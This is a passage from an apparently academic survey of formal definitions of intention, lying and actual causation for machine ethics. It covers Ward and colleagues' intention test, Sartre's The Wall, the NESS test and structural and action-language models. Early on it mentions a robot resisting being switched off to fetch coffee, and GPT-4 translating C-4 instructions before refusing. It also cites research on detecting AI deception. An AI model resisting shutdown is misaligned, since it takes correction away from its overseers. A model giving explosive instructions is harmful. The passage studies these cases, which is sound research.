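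Ward and colleagues' main change is to fix an outcome only in certain settings. They consider an algorithm that recommends videos and gets utility when the user watches. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running. The algorithm cannot influence this, but gets more utility from it than from anything else. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep, because that is the best possible outcome, and does not intend the ordinary watching that it brings about. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it intends the ordinary watching and not the "watching" while asleep.

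They also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model of the world. Their proof in fact shows that the decision must pass the stricter but-for test. Under their definition, then, if two assassins fire at the same moment and either bullet would have killed, neither intentionally caused the death, although both fired in order to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition handles this case better, because it implies that each assassin intended the death as long as each thought the other might miss.

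Means count as intended under Ward and colleagues' definition, so if a robot can fetch coffee only by resisting being switched off, it intends to resist. A diagram of the model shows what an agent could intend, since an intended outcome must lie on a path of causal influence from the decision to the agent's utility. If Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and the fire destroys Alice's car, he does not intend to destroy the car, because only the payment lies on such a path.

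Nobody can read a trained system's utilities directly, so Ward and colleagues add a behavioural version of the test. An observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system changes its policy. They prove that this test matches the original definition if the system would respond to every such intervention with an optimal policy and changes its policy only to gain utility.

They apply the test to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to collect a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When experimenters put the coin in front of it, the agent still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its policy. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course, so it intended to get the coin.

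Ward and colleagues tested the language model GPT-4 by using sentences in the prompt as interventions. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin instead. Because its advice changed once help was already coming, GPT-4 had intended the user to get help, according to the behavioural test.

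Another conversation shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues offer two other explanations: GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user mentioned C-4, or the extra sentence may have changed the balance between its goals of being helpful and being harmless. The conversations are demonstrations, not a measured experiment, and they do not show which explanation is correct.

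*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) gives more reason for caution. The experimenters interrupted a model's reasoning about a move on a grid and inserted a sentence asserting that its second-choice move was correct. They analysed 201 cases in which the model eventually made a different move without the sentence. When the probability of that original move was below 0.7, the model always switched to the suggested one. Even when the probability was at least 0.95, it switched in 62.5% of cases. These sentences recommended an action, whereas Ward and colleagues' sentences reported an outcome, but the result shows that a change in behaviour may come from the wording alone. A test of intention would therefore need control sentences that do not affect the outcome.

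*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess what an animal wants and infer its beliefs from what it does. With a language model, both goals and beliefs are uncertain, so many combinations of the two fit the same behaviour. Evidence from inside the model may help narrow them down. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites studies which found that language models choose some later outputs before generating the words that lead up to them.

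*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) gives a different definition of intention for agents with perfect information in Markov decision processes, which are models where each action leads to new states with given probabilities. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) applies Ward and colleagues' definition to a system's design, so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the system's structure. No one then has to find out what the system believes, but this approach arguably captures the designers' intentions rather than the system's.

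### A lie that comes true

Beliefs also determine whether a statement is a lie. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, October 2026) extended the ASP approach from physical actions to statements. Its program has one set of causal rules and two sets of facts, one for what the speaker believes and one for what is true. The rules derive a decision's expected consequences from the first set and its real consequences from the second.

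Their example is Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, set in the Spanish Civil War. Falangist soldiers want to kill Ramon Gris and ask their prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where he is. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. In Icard and colleagues' simplified version, Pablo first says that Ramon is in Madrid. When the soldiers press him again, he names the cemetery. But Ramon has moved to the cemetery, where they find and kill him.

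In simplified notation, two of the causal rules are:

```
checks(X,L,Z) ← tells(Y,X,at(Z,L)), finds_credible(X,at(Z,L))
kills(X,Z)    ← checks(X,L,Z), at(Z,L)
```

If Y tells X that Z is at place L, and X finds this credible, X checks there. If Z is there, X kills Z. Other rules cover harm to Pablo if he refuses to answer, says something implausible, or is caught lying before he can escape. A killing has a utility of −4 and harm to Pablo −3. The decisions then work out as follows:

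| Pablo's decision | What he expects | What would really happen |
|---|---|---|
| Name the family's house | Ramon dies (−4) | They find nobody and harm Pablo (−3) |
| Name the cemetery | They find nobody and harm Pablo (−3) | Ramon dies (−4) |
| Name Madrid and escape while they search | Nobody suffers (0) | They do not believe him and harm him (−3) |
| Stay silent | They harm Pablo (−3) | They harm Pablo (−3) |

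The program classifies a statement as honest if the speaker believes it and as true if it matches the facts. Icard and colleagues call "Madrid" an objective lie because it is dishonest and false, and "the cemetery" an erroneous lie because it is dishonest but true.

They connect the story to a dispute from the 1790s. Benjamin Constant argued that we owe the truth only to those who have a right to it, and that a murderer looking for his victim has no such right. Kant replied that the duty to be truthful has no exceptions. He added that a liar is responsible for the harm that follows, since speakers control whether they are sincere but not whether what they say is true.

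The program has several evaluators:

- The deontological evaluator forbids both lying and enabling a killing.
- The principle-based evaluators forbid enabling a killing that the speaker anticipates, and forbid lying with one exception. In one version, the exception is that the listener is a murderer. In the other, it is that the speaker expects honesty to have worse consequences.
- The consequentialist evaluators use either the expected or the real consequences.

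Icard and colleagues first judge each statement by itself, on the assumption that Pablo has no better option:

| Evaluator | Family's house | Madrid | Cemetery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deontological | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Principle-based, both versions | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Expected consequences | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| Real consequences | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |

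The ASP run instead compares whole decisions, including silence and escape. The deontological evaluator still forbids both lies, both principle-based versions still permit them, and the evaluator of real consequences still permits only the Madrid lie. But the evaluator of expected consequences now permits only naming Madrid and escaping, because Pablo expects every other decision to harm someone. It therefore forbids the cemetery lie, which it permitted when judging that lie by itself. Adding silence also gives Pablo a permissible option under the deontological rules, since by staying silent he neither lies nor enables a killing.

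Icard and colleagues then change one parameter at a time. If the listener is not a murderer by nature but a friend with a private motive to kill Ramon, the version that excepts murderers forbids the cemetery lie, while the version that compares consequences still permits it. In another variant, the soldiers really do find Madrid credible. This raises the actual result of naming Madrid and escaping from −3 to 0, but Pablo's expected consequences stay the same because he already believed that the soldiers would go to Madrid. The variant therefore does not break the agreement between the principle-based evaluators and the evaluator of expected consequences, as Icard and colleagues claim, because that agreement had already broken down in the original run.

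The verdict also depends on the utilities. Pablo expects a utility of −3 from the cemetery lie and −4 from honesty, so the version that compares consequences excuses the lie. If harm to Pablo had a utility of −5, that version would forbid the cemetery lie, and the escape from Madrid would be his only excusable lie.

### Deception, nested beliefs and ignorance

Icard and colleagues count any assertion that the speaker does not believe as dishonest. They do not represent the intention to deceive, so an actor speaking lines on stage would break the rule against lying. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) instead defines deceiving as intentionally causing someone else to believe something false that one does not believe oneself. In its example, a weak army deceives its opponent without asserting anything, by defending its position in order to seem strong. By the same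 definition, Pablo did not deceive the soldiers about the cemetery, because the belief he gave them was true.

The program also treats anything missing from a speaker's beliefs as something the speaker believes is false, so a witness who guesses where Ramon is without having any idea counts as a liar. Icard and colleagues' program can't represent slight doubt either. If Pablo had thought there was a 5% chance that Ramon was in the cemetery, his blameworthiness for Ramon's death compared with silence would be 0.05 by Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure, leaving costs aside.

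Nested beliefs (beliefs about other people's beliefs) are also missing. The soldiers' state of mind appears only as a fact about which statements they find credible, so Pablo cannot reason that they expect him to lie and will ignore the true location if he names it.

Culpable ignorance is harder to add, because it concerns what an agent failed to find out. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (2025) uses a logic of knowledge to model a father who unknowingly gives his daughter a poisoned chocolate bar. His ignorance excuses him fully, but the model can also represent him as knowing that someone had already opened the bar, which weakens the excuse. Pablo's beliefs include nothing comparable, so the program would evaluate his lie the same way even if he had refused to listen to a messenger who tried to tell him that Ramon had moved.

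## Where the definitions of cause disagree, and whether norms belong in them

On Beckers's account of responsibility, an agent who did not cause a harm is not responsible for it, however bad the agent's intentions were. Whether an agent is responsible can therefore depend on which definition of cause is used.

### Adding a comparison to the NESS test

Wright opposes counterfactual analyses of causation and is sceptical of definitions based on structural equations. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, replies that structural equations can express Wright's own test. He reads each equation as a bundle of Wright's causal laws. For example, E = A or B contains the laws "if A, then E" and "if B, then E". He then builds up the NESS test in three steps:

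- Some values are *sufficient* for an outcome if the outcome's equation produces it whatever values the other variables take.
- C = c is a *direct NESS-cause* of the outcome if it is sufficient together with some other actual values, and those values are not sufficient without it.
- C = c is a *NESS-cause* if a chain of direct NESS-causes leads from it to the outcome.

This test can count a cause that makes no difference. Beckers proves the point with equations of the following form, to which we can attach a story about a car crash that sets off an airbag:

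```
airbag   := crash
survives := airbag or not crash
```

The driver survives with or without the crash. But the crash directly NESS-causes the airbag to inflate, and the inflation directly NESS-causes the driver's survival, so the crash NESS-causes the survival.

Beckers's counterfactual NESS definition, or CNESS, also compares a cause with its alternatives. The variables between a cause and its outcome form a path. C = c is a CNESS-cause of an outcome if it NESS-causes the outcome along some path, and some other value of C would not have NESS-caused it along that path or any part of it. If the car had not crashed, the absence of a crash would have NESS-caused survival directly, with no variable in between. A direct connection counts as part of every path, so the crash is not a CNESS-cause of survival.

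His main example is a trainee assassin who shoots a victim. If the trainee had lost his nerve, his supervisor would have fired instead:

```
supervisor  := not trainee
victim_dies := trainee or supervisor
```

The trainee's shot leads directly to the death. Not firing would also have led to the death, but through the supervisor's shot. The variable for the supervisor's shot is not on the path from the trainee's shot to the death, so the trainee's shot is a CNESS-cause.

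The but-for test fits the same scheme but uses a stronger comparison. Beckers shows that an outcome depends on an act if the act NESS-causes it and some alternative would have NESS-caused a different outcome. An earlier definition by Beckers and Joost Vennekens required only that the alternative not NESS-cause the same outcome by any route. The trainee did not cause the death under that definition, so Beckers weakened the comparison.

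### Verdicts on five cases

The table shows the results of applying four tests to the trainee's shot and to four cases from earlier sections. "Derived" marks a verdict that follows from the definition but does not appear in the source.

| Act and outcome | But-for test | Halpern-style test of 2015 | CNESS | Action-language NESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint overdetermination: one of two fires that reach a house together | No | Part of a cause | Yes (derived) | Yes |
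| Early preemption: the trainee shoots, so the supervisor does not | No | Yes (derived) | Yes | Yes (derived) |
| Late preemption: Suzy's rock arrives before Billy's | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Switching: an engineer diverts a train between tracks that rejoin | No (derived) | Depends on the variables | Depends on the variables (derived) | Yes (derived) |
| Needless precaution: a bodyguard adds an antidote to unpoisoned coffee | No | Part of a cause | Yes (derived) | No (derived) |

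Sarmiento and colleagues state their verdicts on joint overdetermination and late preemption using the two factories on the lake, and the factory cases have the same form.

The 2015 definition and the action language both count the trainee's shot as a cause of the death. Under the 2015 definition, the victim lives if we remove the trainee's shot while holding fixed that the supervisor did not shoot. In the action language, the trainee's shot made the victim dead, regardless of who else was waiting to shoot.

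Each fire is a CNESS-cause because it is sufficient for the loss of the house, and its absence would not have contributed to the loss. Under the 2015 definition, each fire becomes a full cause if the model records how the house burned. Halpern does this for the forest fire by adding variables for "lightning only", "match only" and "both". If we hold the first two at their actual value of 0 and remove either the lightning or the match, the forest does not burn.

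Switching divides the definitions less than it divides the models:

- If one variable records which track the train takes, its arrival does not depend on that variable, and diverting the train is not a cause under the 2015 definition or CNESS.
- If the model records whether each track is blocked, the answer is still no. For CNESS, diverting the train and a clear right-hand track are together sufficient for its arrival. Not diverting it and a clear left-hand track would also have been sufficient, by an equally direct route.
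- If the model records whether the train travels on each track, the answer is yes. The 2015 definition lets us hold fixed that the train was not on the left-hand track. Under CNESS, the two routes to the destination pass through different variables.

Wright's test without a comparison counts the diversion as a cause even in the model with blocked tracks. Beckers uses an equation of this form to show that, for Wright, it does not matter what else would have been sufficient.

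Under the action-language definition, the antidote does not cause the drinker to be alive, which seems right, but the reason is poor. The drinker is alive at the start and stays alive by inertia, so the only cause of the drinker's being alive is the artificial event before the story begins. The same would be true if the coffee had contained poison and the antidote had saved the drinker. Without a "prevents" relation, the definition by Sarmiento and colleagues treats an antidote that saves the drinker the same as one that was not needed. Berreby and colleagues' conditions for prevention distinguish the two cases, since they require the other preconditions of the death, including the poison, to hold.

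### Different stories with the same equations

The two fires and the needless antidote get the same verdict under every test in the table that can run on structural equations. Their equations show why:

```
house_burns := fire_1 or fire_2
survives    := antidote or no_poison
```

All the variables on the right-hand side are true in both stories, so a definition that uses only the equations and the setting cannot give different answers about the fire and the antidote.

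The same is true of the trainee and the bodyguard whose antidote prompts the assassin to poison the coffee:

```
no_poison := not antidote
survives  := antidote or no_poison
```

These are the trainee's equations with different names. If the trainee caused the death, this bodyguard caused the survival, although he also brought about the danger.

A test therefore needs information beyond the equations to match common intuition in all these cases. Halpern adds a ranking of what is normal, and action languages add times, states and events.

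### May a test break the model's laws?

Sarmiento and colleagues object to tests like Halpern's, which removes Suzy's throw but holds Billy's miss fixed. They argue that such interventions can violate the physical coherence of the world, and so bring something non-factual into an inquiry that should be about facts. They quote a 2018 talk in which Halpern said that fixing Billy's miss was "sort of violating the way the world works". He added that he seemed to need this to get the right results, and that he and his colleagues had tried many other definitions.

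He needed it because the bottle breaks in every solution of the rock-throwing equations in which Billy throws and Suzy does not. So no alternative that obeys the equations and keeps Billy's throw can show that her throw mattered. *Counterfactual Spaces* removes interventions from the foundations of counterfactuals by treating the actual and imagined worlds as parts of one probability space, with any amount of information shared between them. This allows more kinds of question, but the bottle still breaks in any imagined world that obeys these equations and in which Billy throws.

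Beckers reaches the verdict another way. Suzy's throw leads to her hit, which leads to the shattering. If she had not thrown, her failure to hit would also have led to the shattering, but only by letting Billy's rock hit. Billy's hit is not on the actual path from Suzy's throw to the shattering, so her throw is a CNESS-cause. This definition does not require imagining that Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and misses.

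CNESS still uses some impossible combinations of values. A value is sufficient only if it produces the outcome whatever values the other variables take, and Beckers proves that this is equivalent to a statement about interventions on all of them. So to show that Suzy's hit is sufficient, we also consider the case in which both rocks hit the intact bottle, which the model's laws rule out. We apply only one equation to this combination, whereas in Halpern's test we work out a whole alternative history from an impossible combination.

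Sarmiento and colleagues have the better claim to a purely factual test, because their program identifies causes from the trace of what happened. But it doesn't compare those events with any alternative, so it cannot detect that diverting the train made no difference to its arrival.

The best defence of interventions is that they isolate one connection in a system with several. Suppose a building has a main water pump and a backup that starts whenever the main pump stops. To find out whether the main pump is supplying the water, an engineer can disconnect the backup and then switch off the main pump. This breaks the rule that the backup starts, but the engineer still learns something about the main pump. The but-for test also overrides an equation, the one for the act itself. Moreover, a model's laws are summaries that leave things out. "Billy's rock hits if Suzy's does not" ignores gusts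 of wind and passing birds, so Billy can miss, breaking the model's law, without breaking any law of physics.

This answers the charge that the test is not factual, since a given model and setting determine its result, but it does not explain when we should trust that result. Halpern rejects the test's result for the bodyguard who prompts the poisoning because the test imagines the assassin adding poison without the antidote, which contradicts the story. In Billy's case, the test imagines him missing an intact bottle, which contradicts the story just as directly, yet Halpern accepts the result.

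Sarmiento and colleagues add that the dispute over which interventions to permit resembles a choice of policy. But supporters of the NESS test also have to choose between formal versions. Beckers rejects three earlier ones:

- Bochman's version is not transitive, and it leaves out some but-for causes.
- If the trainee does not fire and the supervisor does, Halpern's 2008 version does not count her shot as a cause of the death.
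- A version by Richard Baldwin and Eric Neufeld depends on how we write the equation. Suppose E = A and B, and all three are false. Neither A's nor B's being false then causes E to be false. If we write the same equation as "not E = not A or not B", both do.

Choosing a definition of cause once, for all cases, also differs from deciding who should pay for a particular injury, which is the kind of policy choice Wright wants to keep out of the causal inquiry.

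### The gardener and the stranger

A gardener whose job is to water some plants does not water them, and they die. A passing stranger could have watered them too:

```
plants_die := not (gardener_waters or stranger_waters)
```

Each omission passes the but-for test, so each is also a cause under the 2015 definition and CNESS. But people would ordinarily say that the gardener, not the stranger, caused the plants to die.

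Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock account for this with a ranking of normality, which covers both what usually happens and what ought to happen. An alternative counts in the test only if it is at least as normal as what happened. It would have been more normal for the gardener to water the plants, so his omission is a cause. It would have been less normal for a stranger to do the gardener's job, so the stranger's omission is not. The ranking can also be used to grade causes, since a more normal alternative makes for a better cause.

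The normality ranking separates stories that have the same equations. The needless antidote counts as part of a cause only if the test includes a world where the assassin poisons the coffee and the bodyguard adds no antidote. Halpern argues that this world is not at least as normal as the actual one, so the antidote is not part of a cause. A world in which neither fire reaches the house is normal, so each fire remains part of a cause. He grants that intuitions about the antidote may differ.

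The trainee and the bodyguard who prompts the poisoning are harder to separate. To test whether the trainee's shot is a cause, we consider a world where neither he nor his supervisor fires. To test the antidote, we consider one where the assassin adds poison for no reason. Both worlds go against what the story says someone would do. We can rank the first as normal and the second as abnormal only because people normally do not kill, and should not, so the difference between the causal verdicts comes from a norm about killing.

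The normality ranking can also stop Suzy's throw from counting as a cause. Under the 2015 definition, her throw is a cause only because of an alternative in which she doesn't throw and Billy's accurate throw misses the intact bottle. If that alternative is less normal than what actually happened, it does not count. To keep her throw as a cause, the modeller has to rank Billy's miss as normal enough, and the story contains no independent reason to do so.

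Wright's account and the action-language models keep norms out of the causal test and apply them separately. The test can then count both the gardener's and the stranger's failure to water the plants as causes of the plants' deaths, and an ethical rule can assign blame to whoever had a duty to water them. The result is the same as in Halpern and Hitchcock's approach, with the gardener to blame and not the stranger, but the norm appears in one place, where a programmer can inspect or replace it. This works only if the causal model represents omissions. The language of Sarmiento and colleagues does not, so their program would attribute the deaths to neither person.

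Including norms in the test for causation creates a problem when the norms themselves are in question. Suppose every factory on a river dumps waste in it, and the waste from one of them kills the fish in a side channel. If we rank alternatives by what usually happens, it would have been less normal for this factory not to dump, so we exclude that alternative and the dumping does not count as a cause of the deaths. If we rank them by what ought to happen, it does. Halpern and Hitchcock could reply that we should use the ranking to grade causes rather than exclude them, so the dumping would still count as a weak cause. But a supervisor judging whether a practice is acceptable needs to know what the practice causes before it can settle what the norm should be.

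### Who caused the shortage of pens?

Experiments suggest that norms affect how people use the word "cause". Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008), in *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment*, gave participants a story about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. The department lets administrative assistants take them but expects professors to buy their own. One morning, a professor and an assistant each take a pen. Later, the receptionist needs to write down an important message and has no pens left. On a rating scale, participants tended to agree that the professor caused the problem and disagree that the assistant did, although both had taken a pen.

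If the receptionist would have had a pen if either the professor or the assistant had not taken one, all four tests in the table count both acts as causes. Halpern and Hitchcock's ranking explains why the ratings differ, because it would have been more normal for the professor to follow the rule than for the assistant to give up a pen she was allowed to take.

Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann (2016), in *How Prescriptive Norms Influence Causal Inferences*, defend a rival explanation. They argue that the question whether someone caused a problem can be understood as being about the person's causal contribution or about whether the person is accountable. If participants understand it as being about accountability, their answers should depend on whether the person knew the rule and acted intentionally, as well as on whether the person broke it. Samland and Waldmann report five experiments that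 favour this explanation over both the view that people prefer to imagine alternatives to abnormal acts and the view that a wish to blame makes people exaggerate a wrongdoer's causal influence.

On their account, the pen study is compatible with a causal concept that has no norms in it. But even if the ordinary concept does include norms, that would not settle what a machine should compute. A supervisor passes its causal verdicts to ethical rules, which apply norms of their own. If the causal test has already ruled out the assistant as a cause because she followed the rule, the ethical rules are never applied to her contribution, while the professor's breach counts against him twice, first in the causal test and again in the ethical rules.

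The norm may also be bad. If the department allowed men to take pens but forbade women to, people who accepted this rule might say that a woman who took one caused the shortage. A machine that copied their use of "cause" would present their prejudice as a finding about causes.

Evidence about how people use the word "cause" matters more when a machine has to explain itself. A user who asks why the plants died does not want a list of everyone who could have watered them. The machine can find all the causes with a test that ignores norms, then use a ranking like Halpern and Hitchcock's to choose which to mention first.

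Both sides of the dispute over norms rely on intuitions about cases. Sarmiento and colleagues reject the but-for test partly because readers will find its result for the factories unacceptable. Beckers criticises definitions in Halpern's tradition for fitting many examples with little systematic motivation. He prefers to argue from principles, such as the principle that anything an outcome depends on is a cause of it. But he too gave up an earlier definition because it did not count the trainee assassin as a cause.

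### One definition or several

Some philosophers conclude that no single definition is enough. In *Two Concepts of Causation* (2004), Ned Hall argued that people use "cause" both for dependence, where the effect would not have happened without the cause, and for production, where a process leads from the cause to the effect. The plants' death depended on the gardener's omission, although no process led from the omission to their death. The trainee's shot produced a death that would have happened without it.

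Researchers who work with one definition often don't claim that it captures the nature of causation. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that a definition is the right one, and that the most one can hope to show is that it is useful. Woydt and colleagues adopt his 2015 definition as "one of several proposals", because it is clear and takes comparatively little computation to check.

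If usefulness is the standard, an ethical agent may need different tests for different tasks:

- To choose between options, it needs to know what difference each would make. An engineer deciding whether to divert a train can ignore the diversion if the tracks rejoin.
- To apply a rule against killing, it needs to know whether an act contributed to a death, even if someone else was standing by to kill the victim.
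- To give credit for rescues, it needs a test that excludes needless antidotes, and dangers that the rescuer created.

One objection to pluralism is that people can choose the definition of cause that favors them. If a machine polluted a lake while another factory was also polluting it, the machine's operator would prefer the but-for test and the victims would prefer the NESS test. Pluralism is safe only if whoever writes an ethical rule also specifies its definition of cause, before anyone knows whose conduct the rule will be applied to.

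## What each kind of model can and cannot express

A definition of cause can use only the distinctions that its model records, so a test that uses only equations cannot distinguish the needless antidote from the two fires. In *Causality and Counterfactuals in the Situation Calculus*, Hopkins and Pearl (2007) argue that structural equations suit general questions, such as how pesticide use affects crop yield, but not questions about particular events. Pearl helped to develop structural equation models, which he and Hopkins compare to propositional logic because the models consist of variables with values and do not represent objects, relationships or time.

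### A candle and an alarm clock

A man blows out a candle that has five minutes of wax left. Did he cause the room to be dark an hour later? Hopkins and Pearl expect people to say no, because the candle would have burned out by then. In another story, a man sets an alarm clock. His wife would have set it for the same time, but she finds that he has already done so. Here they expect people to say that he caused the alarm to go off. The equations for the two stories are the same apart from the names:

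```
wax_runs_out := not blows_out
room_dark    := blows_out or wax_runs_out

wife_sets    := not man_sets
alarm_rings  := man_sets or wife_sets
```

The same equations describe the trainee assassin and his supervisor, and under Halpern and Pearl's definition both men are causes. Hopkins and Pearl attribute the difference to the kind of effect. Darkness is an enduring condition, whereas an alarm going off is an event, and they think people apply a stricter counterfactual test to conditions. A heart attack can cause a man's death, but in the year 3000 it would be odd to say that he is dead because of the heart attack, since he would be dead by then anyway.

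They have two further complaints. One is that equations do not distinguish acting from failing to act. Suppose two assassins shoot a man, either bullet is enough to kill him, and a bystander could have blocked the first bullet but did not:

```
man_dies := (no_block and shot_1) or shot_2
```

The first shot and the bystander's inaction play the same role in this equation, although Hopkins and Pearl would count only the shot as a cause. Marking which events are omissions would not be enough to settle such cases, because people do count the gardener's failure to water the plants as a cause. The other complaint is that a structural model needs separate variables for each rock. A language with objects can state once that a rock breaks a bottle it hits, and then list the rocks.

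The usual reply about time is that a modeller can give each variable a time index, as Halpern and Pearl did for the bottle. One variable then records whether the candle is alight at minute 1, and another whether it is alight at minute 60. By the but-for test, the man caused the candle to be out at minute 1 but did not cause the darkness at minute 60. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, the answer for minute 60 depends on whether the model has variables for the remaining wax. If it does, we can hold fixed the fact that the wax never ran out. Without the man's breath, the candle would then burn for the whole hour, so under this definition he caused the darkness at minute 60.

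Action languages do not give the expected answer either. Blowing out the candle makes "the candle is alight" false, and it stays false. Under the NESS definition, the man therefore caused the darkness an hour or a century later, and he is also its achievement cause. These languages distinguish events from conditions, but their definitions of cause do not apply a stricter test to conditions than to events.

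Hopkins and Pearl's own proposal uses the situation calculus. Its axioms specify when an action is possible but not which actions occur, so the proposal adds a list of actions for the program to attempt in order. In their firing squad example, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. To find out what would have happened if the second rifleman had fired without a signal, we delete the signal and force the second shot. The first rifleman cannot shoot because he has seen no signal, and the prisoner dies from the second shot. Batusov (2019), in *Logical Foundations for AC*, objects that such an intervention ignores the forced action's preconditions, and that Hopkins and Pearl never defined actual cause.

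### The light switch as equations

The light-switch program translates into one equation for each time step:

```
L(t+1) = On(t) or (L(t) and not Off(t))
```

`L(t)` means that the light is on at time t, and `On(t)` and `Off(t)` mean that someone presses the corresponding button at time t. The term `L(t) and not Off(t)` replaces the inertia rule. If the light is off at first and someone presses "on" at time 0, the light is on at times 1, 2 and 3 in the equations, as in the program. If we intervene to remove the press, the light is off at all three times. So the translation preserves the course of events and the effects of changing an action. But each fluent needs its own persistence term, while a logic program can have one inertia rule for all of them.

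Now suppose someone presses "on" again at time 1, when the light is already on. Under the 2015 definition, neither press alone causes the light to be on at time 2, because the other would have been enough. The two presses together are the cause, so the useless press has the same status as the one that turned on the light. The NESS language gives a better result, because the second press has no actual effect and only the first is a cause.

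To get this result from equations, the modeller has to add a variable `E(t)` for the event of the light coming on:

```
E(t)   = On(t) and not L(t)
L(t+1) = E(t) or (L(t) and not Off(t))
```

The light behaves as before, unless someone presses both buttons at once while it is on. `E(1)` is 0, because the light was already on at time 1. If we hold `E(1)` at 0 and remove the first press, the light is off at time 2, so the first press is a cause by itself and AC3 excludes the second. `E(1)` plays the same role as Billy's miss in the bottle story. A modeller who leaves it out gets the wrong verdict and cannot tell from the model that it is wrong.

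Preventing an event also differs from making a fact false. Someone who presses "off" makes it false that the light is on. Someone who cuts the wire while the light is off leaves the light as it was, but stops it from coming on when another person presses "on". With a variable `W(t)` for an intact wire, the equation becomes:

```
E(t) = On(t) and W(t) and not L(t)
```

Cutting the wire passes the but-for test as a cause of `E(1) = 0`. But the equations do not show that this 0 means an event did not occur, while the 0 in `L(2) = 0` means a fact is false. The modeller has to label the variables as events or facts and define preventing an event as causing its variable to be 0. The NESS language already separates events from facts, but its program does not link the cut wire to the darkness, for the same reason it did not link the life-saving antidote to the drinker's survival.

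Structural models in general can also be translated into other formalisms. In *Pearl's Causality in a Logical Setting*, Bochman and Lifschitz represent them in the causal calculus, which Norman McCain and Hudson Turner introduced in 1997 for reasoning about action. The representation preserves the solutions of the equations and the results of interventions. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) turns structural models into trees of states in which each level settles one variable. A default action at each level gives the variable the value from its equation, and any other action is an intervention. For true-or-false variables, the paper recovers the but-for test and a Halpern-style definition of actual cause in these trees.

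A definition of cause written for one kind of model can also be used in others. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) extracts the main features of Halpern's definition so that it applies to any model in which counterfactuals are defined. This includes models that allow backtracking, which means supposing that an event had been different and reasoning back to what would have led to the change.

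### Infinitely many variables and continuous time

Finite equations cover the light only up to a chosen time. Extending them forever causes no difficulty as long as time has a first step, because each value then follows from earlier ones. Peters and Halpern (2021), in *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables*, show what happens when there is nowhere to start:

```
X1 = X2,  X2 = X3,  X3 = X4, ...
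```

The equations have two solutions even though no variable depends on itself. Every variable is 0 in one solution and 1 in the other. Continuous time has the same problem. A system's state at any moment depends on its earlier states, and there is always another moment between any two, so we can't calculate the values one after another.

A modeller can approximate continuous time with small steps, but must then design approximate equations for each system and check that the step size does not affect the results. Peters and Halpern instead drop the requirement for equations. Their generalised models directly specify which outcomes are possible for each setting and each permitted intervention. For a physical system, these outcomes are the solutions of its differential equations. Even with finitely many variables, generalised models can represent some situations that structural equations cannot.

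These models have no causal graph, so many of the standard tools for analysing structural models do not apply. Halpern's definition of actual cause still carries over almost unchanged, because it needs only the outcomes of interventions. The 2021 paper had already given a definition of actual cause for such models, although Khan and colleagues write that a 2022 paper by Halpern and Peters gives none. Their stronger objection is that these models are not grounded in a theory of action, so it is unclear how to represent changes that do not persist, the dependence of one event on another, or the order in which events occur. Earlier, Ibeling and Icard (2019) extended ordinary structural models to infinitely many variables in *On Open-Universe Causal Reasoning*.

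### Laws that leave the outcome open

In an ordinary structural model, chance is part of the setting. A variable outside the model determines how a coin would land if tossed, even if nobody tosses it. In *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024), Beckers lets an equation permit several values, such as both heads and tails for a tossed coin. A solution assigns each variable a value that its equation permits. Even an acyclic model may then have several solutions for one setting, or none if an equation sometimes permits no value. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) defines actual cause for these models.

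It is less clear what would have happened if someone had tossed a coin. *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) uses essentially the same models as Beckers but interprets counterfactuals differently. Suppose a government tosses a coin to decide whether to declare a suicidal war, and the coin lands heads, which means peace. According to the paper, Beckers's counterfactuals seem to keep everything in the actual world except what the supposition changes. The coin therefore still lands heads, and tossing it looks like a good policy.

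This objection matters for a supervisor that chooses between actions, because it has to consider every way the coin could land. It matters less for judging a past action, where the coin's actual result may be one of the facts to explain. A supervisor that does both would need both kinds of counterfactual. Khan and colleagues also cite work from 2025 that extends achievement causes in the situation calculus to nondeterministic domains.

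### What the action languages in ethics leave out

Sarmiento and colleagues assume that time advances in steps up to a fixed end, that the effects of events are certain, and that a finite list of true-or-false fluents describes the world. These are the usual assumptions of classical planning, where a program looks for a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. Sarmiento and colleagues decided against existing languages that allow simultaneous events because one is designed for nondeterministic actions and another for actions that take time.

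They also left out conditional effects, for reasons of implementation. A button that turns a light on when it is off, and off when it is on, is therefore not a single event in their language. The modeller can make the press set a fluent `pressed` and add two automatic events:

```
turn_on:   if pressed and not light,  then light and not pressed
turn_off:  if pressed and light,      then not light and not pressed
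```

This adds a time step and changes what counts as a cause. The triggering conditions for `turn_on` now include the light being off, so whoever last turned it off becomes a NESS-cause of its being on. This result is defensible for such a button, because the press would have turned the light off if it had been on. Sarmiento and colleagues cite Bernhard Nebel's general method for removing conditional effects.

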